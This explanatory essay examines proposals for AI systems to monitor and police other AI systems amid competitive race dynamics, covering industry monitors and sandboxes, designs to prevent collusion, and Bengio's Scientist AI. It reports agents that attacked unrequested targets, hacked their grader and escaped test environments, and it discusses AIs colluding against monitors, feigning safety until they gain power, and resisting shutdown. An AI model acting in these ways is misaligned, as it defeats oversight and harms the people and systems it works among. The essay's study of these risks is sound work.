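# AI Policing AI as an Answer to Arms-Race Risk: The Argument, the Objections and the Evidence

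## What the reply says and which danger it answers

AI policing is the use of AI systems to detect, investigate, block or shut down harmful conduct by other AI systems. In debates about AI risk, people mostly raise the idea in reply to the warning that competition between companies, and between states, will produce dangerous AI systems. They answer that other AIs will catch the dangerous ones.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a short version of the reply in December 2024, when an ABC News interviewer asked what three things he would order if he were emperor of the world for an hour. Schmidt named two. The West should win the race, which meant more money, hardware and people, and somebody should identify the worst possible cases and build a second system to watch the first. He said humans would not be able to police AI, but "AI systems should be able to police ...",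 a line that The Hill's *Former Google CEO* also reported. He added that people should think seriously about unplugging any AI that can improve itself. Still, the remark about policing came straight after the order to win, and people often use the reply as a reason to keep racing.

### How a race makes developers careless

A race here means competition in which each developer or state moves faster, and takes less care, than it would if its rivals held back. In the same interview, Schmidt said that companies spend a great deal of time testing that their models will not, for example, show a user how to build a nuclear weapon, but that competition is so fierce that one company may decide to skip those tests and release something harmful. When asked whether anyone would know, he said that we would find out afterwards.

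Suppose a lab can gain a three-month lead by skipping three months of tests. Skipping them raises by *p* the chance of an accident that would cost the world *H*, and the lab would bear only a share *s* of that cost, through lawsuits and lost customers. The lab gains by skipping the tests whenever the lead is worth more to it than *s* × *p* × *H*. If *p* is 1%, *H* is $100 billion and *s* is a tenth, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the lab bears only $100 million of it, so it gains by skipping the tests for any lead worth more than $100 million to it.

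Rivals make this worse because they make the three-month wait riskier. A lab without competitors would lose three months' revenue by waiting, while a lab with competitors might lose its customers and investors to whoever shipped first. The remedy depends on what the labs want. If each lab would rather cut the tests whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma), a promise to test would do little without someone to enforce it. If each lab would gladly test if it could be sure the others were testing too, mistrust keeps them racing, and inspection might be enough to end the race.

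Some of the people running the race describe it in these terms. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", which can make every other risk of AI more acute.

Politicians apply the same reasoning to states by pointing to the rival country. On 14 September 2026 reporters asked the US vice president, JD Vance, about calls over the previous weekend to pause AI development. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), Vance said that the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that China was running a "long-term AI race" against America, which had to stay ahead. He left it implicit that the United States cannot stop alone. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, supplied that step the next day, saying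 that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. President Trump had given the same reason the day before Vance spoke, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

People in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that also reports Johnson's remark, quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. If Chinese officials share that view, China may not respond to American restraint by holding back too, and both countries will find it harder to give up the belief that stopping alone is useless.

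### Misaligned AI and misuse

Careless development can lead to harm in two ways. The AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. People may also misuse it by directing it to do harm, and Amodei gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples.

For misalignment, Amodei's example is an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears a swarm that is just as misaligned and much more capable. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,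 putting the general worry more starkly: "we could lose control of the future to AI."

The difference between misuse and misalignment matters for policing AI with AI. When a person misuses an AI, the ordinary police can look for that person, and the model itself may have no fault beyond doing as it was told. A defender can then run another copy of the same model and expect it to work for the defence. A misaligned AI has no such culprit behind it. Something went wrong in how its developers made it, and a monitor that came out of similar training may have the same flaw. This is why people worry about correlated failure, in which several systems fail in the same cases more often than chance would predict, so that extra systems add little protection.

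### Four jobs for an AI police force

People in this debate use the word "police" loosely, and recently even more so. On 29 September 2026 Trump announced an accord under which top AI companies would "self-police" (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). Companies can oversee themselves with or without AI monitors, so such an accord is separate from AIs policing AIs. Even when people do mean AIs policing AIs, they have at least four different jobs in mind.

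The most modest job is checking a developer's own AIs. A company that runs many agents on its own code can use a monitor, an AI system that watches another AI and flags or blocks its actions. The company is well placed to do this because it owns the logs, can halt any agent, and needs nobody's permission. The weaknesses are that outsiders may not know whether the company does this, and that the monitor will often come from the same maker as the AI it watches.

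Defending other people's systems is a different task. A bank or a hospital uses AI to find flaws in its software before an attacker does, and to spot intruders. It doesn't need to know whose AI is attacking, or whether that AI is misaligned or misused. But this defense can only keep an attacker out. It gives the defender no control over the attacker, and it does nothing about harms that never pass through the defended network, such as advice on making a pathogen.

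Watching rival projects means finding out whether another company or state is building something dangerous or breaking a promise to slow down. The obstacle is access, which the rival must grant or a spy must obtain secretly. Amodei proposes giving the work to outside human evaluators, such as those at the research organisation METR. They would have continuing access to a developer, much as an employee does, like the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. AI monitors could do some of the evaluators' reading. Amodei has committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and asks governments to require the same of its competitors. He hopes for much less with authoritarian governments and acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult.

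The last job is stopping an AI already at large. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The police would then have to find the copies on machines with many different owners in many countries, and delete them faster than they spread. They would also need the legal power to act on other people's computers.

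Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. A monitor that reliably catches a cheating agent inside its own company, with full logs and an off switch, may be useless against a botnet.

### The reply as an argument

Set out step by step, the reply has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous AIs will appear, because nobody can stop the race.
2. Humans are too slow to catch them.
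3. Other AIs of similar ability will be at hand.
4. Those AIs can be trusted.
5. People will deploy those AIs where they are needed and allow them to act.

So the danger is contained.

Few people who give the reply state all five premises. Schmidt, in his two sentences, says only that humans are slow and AI systems are capable. But the conclusion depends just as much on the unstated premises, because even a capable monitor can't contain anything unless people can trust it and have switched it on.

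Supporters of a slowdown dispute the premise that nobody can stop the race. Vance's and Johnson's remarks support, at most, the claim that nobody can stop alone, but nearly all the people who want to slow down propose doing it together. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Amodei's own plan begins with the embedded evaluators, moves to common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He does not want to halt the training of models, but thinks that even an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce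 the risk.

It is unclear whether any of this is politically possible. Vance said that it felt "a little bit weird" to have AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and he suspected a Trojan horse. A deal with Beijing seems to have been an open question too. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before a planned meeting of the two presidents, also advises readers in its full headline not to count them out.

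If the supporters of a slowdown are right, AI police would still be useful, and a slower race would leave more time to build them. But AI police could no longer be used as an argument against slowing down.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that humans are too slow for the parts of the work that happen at machine speed. Amodei's evaluators are people, but they have some time to think because their task is to inspect how a company trains and safeguards its models. The premise also creates a problem for those who rely on it, because humans who are too slow to catch a dangerous AI as it acts are also too slow to correct an AI police force as it acts, so the police must already be trustworthy before an emergency starts.

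The other positions differ on the remaining premises, which concern ability, trust and deployment. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun represent the view that competition will produce AI police by itself, so that all three premises will come true without planning. Others think that AI police are necessary and possible, but dispute that the premises on trust and deployment will come true unaided. They think careful developers must build AI police deliberately, and must stay near the front of the race to do it.

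Critics of reliance on AI police also doubt that AIs of similar ability will always be available to do the monitoring. The most advanced AI may for a time have no equal, and a wide capability gap (the difference in ability between a watched AI and its monitor) could leave the monitor unable to understand what it sees. Their main objection, though, concerns trust. The police might fail at the same moment and for the same reason as the AIs they watch, either because both have the same fault or through collusion, which is cooperation between AIs against the people who set them to check one another. These two doubts make the reply harder to repair because easing one worsens the other. A weaker monitor is easier to trust but also easier to fool, while a monitor as able as the AI it watches would itself need monitoring.

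Deployment raises more ordinary doubts about money and authority. A developer has to give up extra money, time or performance to run monitors, so the lab that skipped three months of tests has the same reason to skip the monitor. And an AI with the authority to enter other people's computers and shut down rival systems would give whoever controls it a great deal of power. Besides loss of control, the other danger Altman names is that one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

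The reply also depends on what "contained" means. Ordinary police forces are useful even though they don't prevent all crime, because a society can survive the crimes they miss. An AI police force that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would likewise be excellent against fraud, but that record would be much less reassuring against an AI that could do irreversible damage. If each attempt independently has a 99% chance of failing, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. People who expect AI crime to be a stream of recoverable incidents can therefore accept the reply with much weaker police than people who fear a single irreversible one.

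## The view that competition will produce AI police by itself

Optimists about AI policing think the race to build AI will also produce the AIs that guard against its dangers. If many companies build AI systems of similar ability, each system will have rivals capable of monitoring and opposing it, and everyone whom a stranger's AI could harm will have a reason to run one for protection. Nobody has to trust AI in general, because each AI answers to a different owner. Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun and the novelist David Brin have each given a version of this argument, and each relies on a different mechanism.

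### Huang: defenders outnumber attackers

Huang made this argument on the podcast The Joe Rogan Experience in December 2025. According to *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan* (Ticong, 2025), he called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely". He said that progress comes "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead" and that the major developers advance at roughly the same pace, which leaves little room for one system to get far ahead of the others.

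He then compared AI to computer security, in remarks that Security Business' *What Cybersecurity Teaches Us About Surviving AI* (2026) quotes at length. He said that attacks happen constantly, all over the world, yet he and Rogan could sit and talk because so much defensive technology is at work, including huge numbers of AI agents. In his account, the defense succeeds because competing companies act as one community, telling each other what they detect and sharing each patch (a correction to faulty software) with everybody. He expects the same with AI. If someone else's AI does something surprising, his own will examine it, and as he put it, "My AI is going to take care of me."

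Outnumbering attackers would help defenders much only if they shared what they learned, since an attacker can pick one target while defenders must protect all of them. Suppose a method of attack works against 10,000 companies, and each victim has a 5% chance of noticing it. The attacker can hit most of them if victims keep quiet, but only about 20 on average if the first victim to notice warns everyone and they all install a patch at once.

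But that figure assumes that victims notice independently. If all 10,000 companies run the same monitor, which either recognises the method or doesn't, the chance that anyone notices stays at 5% however many companies the attacker hits. The figure also assumes that the world can tolerate 20 victims, as it can when passwords are stolen but not when someone releases an engineered pandemic. And defenders have a 5% chance of noticing only if their AIs are not far behind the attacker's, so Huang's argument needs the leading AI to stay only slightly ahead.

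O'Malley (2026) provides some support for that in *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy*, where he points out that Chinese AI has consistently lagged American AI by only months. He also wants to use AI to fight AI, but the small gap alarms him because it means that restraint in one country would not keep powerful AI out of other hands. A gap small enough to give every defender a good AI also gives one to every attacker. And a lead of a few months is not small if a new model can do much that the previous one couldn't.

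### LeCun: a specialist beats a generalist

LeCun's argument dates from 2019, when he worked at Facebook. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article in Scientific American in which they argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A debate with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, followed on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it. Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

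LeCun replied with five points, including that designers would build safeguards into a machine's objectives and add new ones when it behaved badly in ways they had not foreseen. His fifth point was that a second machine, built only to neutralise an evil superintelligent one, "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones. When Bengio later described such defenders as military robots, LeCun objected that they would be "akin to the police", with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. He meant them as a backup in the unlikely event that the safeguards failed, whereas Schmidt's version of the reply relies on them much more heavily.

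Specialist AIs may not always beat general ones. Chess programs were good evidence in 2019 that specialists win, but chess has fixed rules and a small board, while an AI loose in the world could use any skill it has. A defender that must anticipate financial fraud, software attacks and orders for dangerous biological materials needs to understand finance, programming and biology, so it can't be very specialized.

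LeCun is more likely to be right if the defender's task is narrower. Another of his five points was that even the most intelligent machine depends on physical equipment, which something much less intelligent can attack, just as a virus can kill a person. A defender that only has to find the equipment and cut its power or network connection doesn't need to know what the AI is thinking. That might work well against an AI in one known data centre, but it would work much less well against copies spread over thousands of hijacked computers. LeCun's condition about computing resources also matters, because somebody must buy enough of them for the defence and keep them ready.

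Zador also suggested that people could deter attacks by building "protector robots" whose sole aim was to prevent other robots from killing humans. Killing would then be a risky plan for a coffee robot. This could work without any fighting, but only if the coffee robot expects the protectors to catch it and cares what happens if they do.

Bengio also worried that future AIs might be clever enough to foil human attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful AIs to set those objectives, and he compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator learns to produce fakes while a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. Bengio, who co-invented the method, replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against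 a discriminator that has stopped learning will settle on a single kind of output. If the same holds for policing, training an AI against a fixed monitor would teach it to find the monitor's weak spot, so the police AIs would have to keep learning for as long as the AIs they watch do.

### Brin: rivals with a reason to inform

Brin made his proposal in the Wired essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, which appeared during the first widespread calls for a moratorium on AI development. He thinks the only way anyone has ever restrained powerful people is by making them compete and hold one another to account, as rival lawyers and corporations do. He argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so people should "sic them on each other".

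AIs would be rewarded for exposing each other's bad behaviour, perhaps with more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Regulators would not have to define every offence in advance, and the method could keep working as AIs became more intelligent, since the informers would improve along with the offenders. Brin has endorsed a similar scheme for science on his blog, with cash prizes for whistleblowers on top of the competitiveness that already makes scientists check each other's work.

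Rewards only motivate an AI to report another if the two are distinct. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and it isn't obvious what one copy would gain by reporting another. Brin therefore wants AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each AI above a certain level of ability would keep an identifying "Soul Kernel" in one specific piece of hardware. Customers and rival AIs could query the kernel and refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. An informer also needs evidence, the skill to investigate it, and somewhere to report it. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of letting AIs report misconduct, argues that AIs working inside companies already have the evidence, because agents can read files and staff messages, and monitors can read other AIs' logs.

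Someone must also judge the accusations, since an AI that earns computing power by accusing rivals has a reason to accuse innocent ones. Brin declines to design the courts or the police procedure. This gap is serious because people who can't follow what AIs are doing may also be unable to tell a true accusation from a false one. A supporter could answer that checking an accusation is usually easier than discovering the offence, because the accuser can point to the exact transfer or line of code. Easier checking doesn't help, though, if the AIs gain more by colluding than by informing on each other.

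Brin is also less optimistic than his place in this debate suggests. In his scheme, AIs police each other by competing, but people must first create the identities, the rewards and the arena, and he thinks this is urgent. He ends by admitting that he doesn't know whether the scheme will work, though he believes nothing else can.

### What industry had taken up by autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, much of the industry talked this way. In an Axios article of 29 September, *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported that executives and researchers saw more AI as the surest answer to a growing security crisis. Researchers were then investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents involving AI, while the public had heard of dozens. Companies were using AI to detect intrusions, write patches and attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

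Microsoft, Cisco, Google and the security company CrowdStrike had all introduced AI models focused on cybersecurity, which resemble LeCun's specialists. Huang's sharing community also had an organisation by then. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop and share open security tools, with members including Microsoft, Cisco, IBM, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia promised the alliance open models, data and research, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. In Bomey and Sabin's account, the closest equivalent to Brin's informers is a proposed framework for reporting incidents and preserving records, which would give investigators a kind of flight recorder for agents.

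Most of this activity consists of buyers defending their own systems, so they get the benefit themselves. Even there, some security teams were already overwhelmed by the choice of products, and Bomey and Sabin conclude that AI police will be necessary but won't appear automatically.

### Nvidia's platform

Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations. One of its two parts, OpenShell, is free, open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, which isolates it and restricts its access to files and networks. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell*, a supervisor program outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests against a policy. The policy denies everything by default and grants only what the task needs. For example, it may let an agent read records through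 a service but not change them. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and supplies them only after a request has passed its checks. Another tool uses formal logic to prove that a policy's permissions stay within the operator's limits or to find an action that would exceed them.

Sentry, the other part, runs on a separate Nvidia chip. In the company's largest systems, this chip sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the AI model that directs the agent (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry watches the agent constantly. Nvidia says that if the agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it within milliseconds (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*).

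Nvidia compares this to the web browser. In its account, the internet became safe when browsers began treating the code in web pages as untrusted and isolating each page from the rest of the computer, so nobody had to rely on web developers to behave well.

The comparison is apt, and it shows that most of the platform isn't AI policing. OpenShell's rules block a forbidden request regardless of how any AI assesses it, just as a browser enforces its limits without judging whether a page is malicious. Nvidia stresses that a model's output cannot influence the enforcement. A fixed limit has no aims, so it can't be misaligned or collude. AI judgment has a smaller role in the platform, where Nvidia expects AI reviewers as well as human ones to assess policy changes. Sentry is also supposed to contain "suspicious behavior", in the words of Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano, and recognising that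 may take more than a list of rules.

Fixed limits are weak against harm that an agent can do through permitted actions. An agent allowed to edit a company's software can plant a hidden flaw using only permitted edits, and only something that understands the code would catch it. Rules also depend on their writers foreseeing what an agent might do. In Bomey and Sabin's article, one AI executive compared the problem to keeping a teenager in at night, when parents can forbid every door and window but never think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. Denying everything by default works well against actions the rule-writers overlooked, but it doesn't fix flaws in the software that enforces the limits. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory. Now it's building the locks*, recalls that in 2025 security researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's own software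 for isolating programs, which made it possible to escape the isolation.

Chan and D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* that Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction" but asked what a good security policy would be. A policy must be strict enough to prevent harm but loose enough to allow useful work. Companies with thousands of different agents will be tempted to have an AI write the policies, which again raises the question of whether that AI can be trusted.

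Boitano said that the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaching Hugging Face if AI labs had been using it to evaluate models. That is plausible, since the agents escaped from a test environment, but the platform restrains only the agents of operators who install it. According to an earlier version of the same story, from the Associated Press, more than 100 companies were using the system at launch, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) describes more than 100 organisations, including energy providers, as backing it, which could mean much less than running it on their agents. Neither number bears on the risk from a rival who declines to install it, or from an AI already at large.

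### Who profits from the view

Hong notes that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, and that a shift towards defending against rogue agents would also increase demand for them. Bomey and Sabin quote a market analyst who makes the same point about monitors, which need their own computing power when they run alongside the agents they watch. Security companies sell AI defences, and LeCun worked for a company developing AI.

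These interests don't make the view false. Huang says that the AI leaders who warn about the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and if interests were enough to refute a view, both sides' views would be refuted. But interests are a good reason to give less weight to claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as Boitano's about the breach.

Huang told CNBC that everyone needs to hope AI safety is an engineering problem, because "If it's not an engineering problem, it's not solvable." That is a reason to try engineering, but not evidence that engineering will succeed. He added that companies must believe they can solve the problem, because they keep advancing. But a company in a race may keep advancing despite doubting this, because it expects its rivals to advance anyway.

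### How well the police analogy holds

Unlike human police, AI police may work without a system of laws and courts, and they may be copies of the suspects.

LeCun replied that societies have long used laws to control corporations and governments, which are more powerful than any individual. He argued that machines should be easier to control because engineers can change an AI's objectives directly, while laws can only influence people from outside, through rewards and punishments. He conceded that the control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and he considered that failure a more immediate existential threat than AI.

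Courts are harder to replace, because they take months and an AI police force might have to act in milliseconds. The best reply is probably to have the monitor quarantine an agent, which can be undone, and let a person decide later whether to delete it. Huang's cybersecurity analogy also depends less on courts than LeCun's police analogy, because a defender who only keeps intruders out doesn't put anyone on trial.

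The most serious problem is copies. Police officers and burglars are both human, but they have had different lives and want different things, whereas a monitor may have the same flaws as the AI it watches. Brin treats the likeness as an advantage, because watchers "made of the same stuff as the watched" can keep up with them. Competition offers a better answer, because a bank can run one company's agents and buy the monitor from a rival. How much this helps depends on whether the rivals' models have different faults, which competition doesn't guarantee because competitors often copy each other's methods.

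Optimists sometimes assume that the AIs doing the policing will be trustworthy. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, lists "other comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs" among humanity's defences. If developers knew how to make such AIs reliably, misalignment would be a much smaller danger. The argument still works if alignment only occasionally fails, in different models at different times, because aligned AIs would then outnumber misaligned ones, but it doesn't work if many models fail at the same time.

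Russell found Zador's armed protectors "frankly terrifying" and added that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would presumably approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that such robots could also be misaligned, and would be armed. He also suspected that the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept, since LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem and Russell, with human existence at stake, was not.

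## The view that AI police must be built deliberately by careful developers

Other supporters of AI policing doubt that competition will supply it, because a company focused only on its market has too little reason to build trustworthy monitors and deploy them before a disaster. Brin also leans toward this view. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest account of it in essays from 2022 and 2023.

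### Containing careless developers

Karnofsky imagines a company that has good reason to think it will soon build an extremely powerful AI. If the company deploys it hastily, the AI may be misaligned and cause a global catastrophe, but waiting may let somebody less careful deploy a dangerous AI first. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield where each runner wants to lead and a single mine would kill them all.

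Developers racing to build AI also can't easily see the dangers. A developer can penalise an AI whenever it behaves dangerously in training, but the AI may learn either to behave safely or to do so only while people can still stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to tell from how others treat you now how they will treat you once they have power over you. A company can therefore make an AI safe enough to sell while a much larger danger remains.

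He hopes that careful developers and governments will at every moment have enough combined power to contain the careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. On this view, careful developers shouldn't abstain from building AI, because the most powerful AIs would then belong to the careless. They have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower theirs, but slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves.

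Containing dangerous AIs is easier than getting every developer to be careful. Suppose there are 20 developers of equal strength, and each has a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are careful is 0.9^20, or about 12%. But on average 18 will be careful, so the careful side will usually be much stronger. Whether it is strong enough depends on the attack-defence balance, which is how much effort a defender needs to offset a given effort by an attacker. Karnofsky concedes that dangerous AIs might do catastrophic damage even if safe AIs had several times their resources.

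To show what careful developers would do, he invents a company called Magma, which has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable AI, and an international agency that keeps track of AI projects. At first Magma works on making its AIs safe, protects them from thieves and looks for deals with its rivals. Once it has AIs that are both powerful and safe, it sets them to work against the danger from everyone else:

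- They do safety research, so that Magma can build a more capable generation without losing control of it. The agency can then require other developers to do as well in safety tests as Magma's methods allow.
- They assess threats, for instance by demonstrating how an AI could do harm, which might make careless developers more careful.
- They find and patch the security flaws that a misaligned AI would otherwise exploit.
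- They monitor rival projects. Two companies might let each other's AIs look for signs of danger and report only what is relevant. An agency with enough authority might make companies admit its monitors and let those monitors obstruct misaligned AIs, though Karnofsky expects the details to be hard to work out.

He expects a small lead to grow if safe AIs come to outnumber unsafe ones. Customers would prefer AIs they consider safe, so careful developers would gain money and computing power, and the safe AIs would speed up research on their successors. Misaligned AIs would find it harder to earn money or gain allies while competing with so many safe ones.

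But a lead doesn't grow merely because time passes. If every developer's AI doubles in ability every six months, a developer three months ahead will always have an AI about 1.4 times as able as its pursuer's. The ratio grows only if being ahead makes the leader improve faster than the pursuer, but the pursuer can use AI in its research too.

### What care costs

The extra work of making AI safe can also use up a careful developer's lead. Karnofsky considers a case in which a safe AI takes only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, and he still finds it alarming because so many developers might not make the extra effort. If a careful and a careless company have equal resources, the careful one needs 33 months to make the progress the careless one makes in 30, so a three-month lead disappears in less than three years.

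Markets do little to reward much of what he wants careful developers to do, such as keeping discoveries secret, publicising the dangers of their own products or letting rivals inspect them. Competition law may even hinder agreements between rivals. He also thinks that most people pushing AI forward don't believe in catastrophic risk or don't care about it, so they won't slow down just because more worried people do. If he is right about that, mistrust isn't the main thing sustaining the race, and inspection alone would not end it.

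Karnofsky advises supporting careful AI companies, but he calls this the riskiest item on his list. An AI company can do almost unlimited harm. Until its AIs are dangerous, its leaders can argue that they must move fast now to stay relevant later, and they will be tempted to believe that their own AIs are the safe ones. Karnofsky sees no failsafe way for outsiders to judge whether such leaders deserve trust. He disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic and owned equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. This is relevant because Anthropic is the kind of company the argument favours, though it doesn't refute the argument.

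If careful developers can't contain careless ones, Karnofsky's fallback is for governments to suppress dangerous projects with sanctions, cyberattacks or the threat of military force.

Karnofsky's account fills gaps in two premises of the reply by explaining why AIs of similar ability would be available, since careful developers would stay near the front, and who would deploy them. But it doesn't show that anyone can trust those AIs. Magma starts using its AIs for policing only after it has become confident that they are safe, and Karnofsky thinks reaching that point might be easy or fiendishly hard.

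### Making collusion difficult

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can get trustworthy answers from AIs that they don't individually trust. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates an argument from his earlier report on superintelligence. He would divide a large task among many systems. Some AIs would compete to propose plans, and others to find faults in them. Humans would use those criticisms to choose a plan, specialised AIs would carry it out in small steps, and further AIs would check the work and report to people.

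The obvious objection is that the AIs will collude. Drexler responds by listing six conditions that affect how easily they can collude, and he thinks designers control all of them.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | only a few AIs need to take part | many must take part | have several AIs propose answers |
| Defectors | it works even if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it | use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
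| Likeness | the AIs share training and aims | they have different histories and opposed aims | reward critics for finding faults in proposals |
| Contact | any AI can message any other | messages pass through a few narrow channels | allow only the messages that a task requires |
| Repetition | the AIs meet often and see each other's moves | each makes one decision and sees little | use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
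| Knowledge | all of them know the arrangement, and know that the others know | they know little about it | train each AI only on what its task needs |

Suppose an AI designs software and hides a flaw in it. The plan works only if every critic that notices the flaw stays silent. If a critic has never exchanged a message with the designer, is rewarded for finding flaws and won't remember the case tomorrow, it has little to gain from silence and no way to arrange it with the designer.

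Copies of one model are harder to set against each other, because they tend to give the same misleading answer to the same question. Drexler accepts this and would often count a group of copies as one source. But auditors can restart a saved copy many times under altered conditions and compare its answers, which makes lying riskier for the model.

Critics of the proposal point out that leading models learn from much the same text and that many will operate on the internet, where it is hard to limit their contact. Drexler replies that these examples show only that some groups of AIs might collude, and claims that people can build other groups that won't. The logic is good, but a race will not necessarily produce the groups he has in mind. He argues that designers will choose his conditions for such groups anyway because they are also good engineering. Yet companies now sell agents that remember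 earlier work, browse the internet and pass messages to copies of themselves, because customers find such agents useful.

Some of the conditions also make police work harder. Huang's defenders succeed by telling each other what they detect, while Drexler wants AIs to have little contact. A monitor that forgets each case can't notice an attack spread over a month. Designers might get around these limits by having ordinary software pass on patches and logs in a fixed format, so that the monitors can share warnings but not converse.

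Drexler's design supports the premise that people can trust the AI police, but only where the people in charge adopt it. It also depends on his claim that well-arranged AIs will not collude, even when they are far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, disagrees and argues that such AIs would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. Drexler himself says that good behaviour by AIs would not be enough, since the people who deploy them may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. He wants a "stable defense" against that danger, but his conditions don't provide one.

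### A monitor without goals

Drexler accepts that AIs may have bad aims and proposes arranging them so that those aims do little damage. Yoshua Bengio, who sided with those worried about AI risk in the 2019 debate with LeCun, wants a monitor that has no aims at all.

Bengio bases this view on his account of why AIs misbehave. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, he explains that developers first train a model to imitate text written by people with goals of their own, then reward it for completing tasks and pleasing the people who rate its answers. Like Russell's coffee robot, a system that has learned to pursue rewards this way will tend to keep itself running. It will also seek control over its surroundings. Such systems also have a reason to work together when their goals overlap. If Bengio is right, a monitor trained the same way may even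 help the AI it watches.

Bengio's alternative is called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that each action proposed by another AI will cause harm, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the training would differ, including a change to the data. If an engineer has written that a bridge is safe, the system's data record only that the engineer wrote this. The system must use all the evidence, including the engineer's statement, to estimate how likely it is that the bridge is safe. It thus learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached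 by starting from a prior estimate and updating it correctly on all the data.

The other change is that developers don't reward the system for the effects of its answers. It trains on a fixed set of data, and developers must not choose between versions based on those effects. For example, the system would get no reward for a prediction that frightened people into buying more computers for LawZero. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested. It can forecast the consequences of an action, including its own answer, but training gives it no incentive to prefer one consequence to another.

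They then try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their result has the form

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All the predictors that could exist before training can be grouped by how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any one group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a million, the limit would be one in a thousand.

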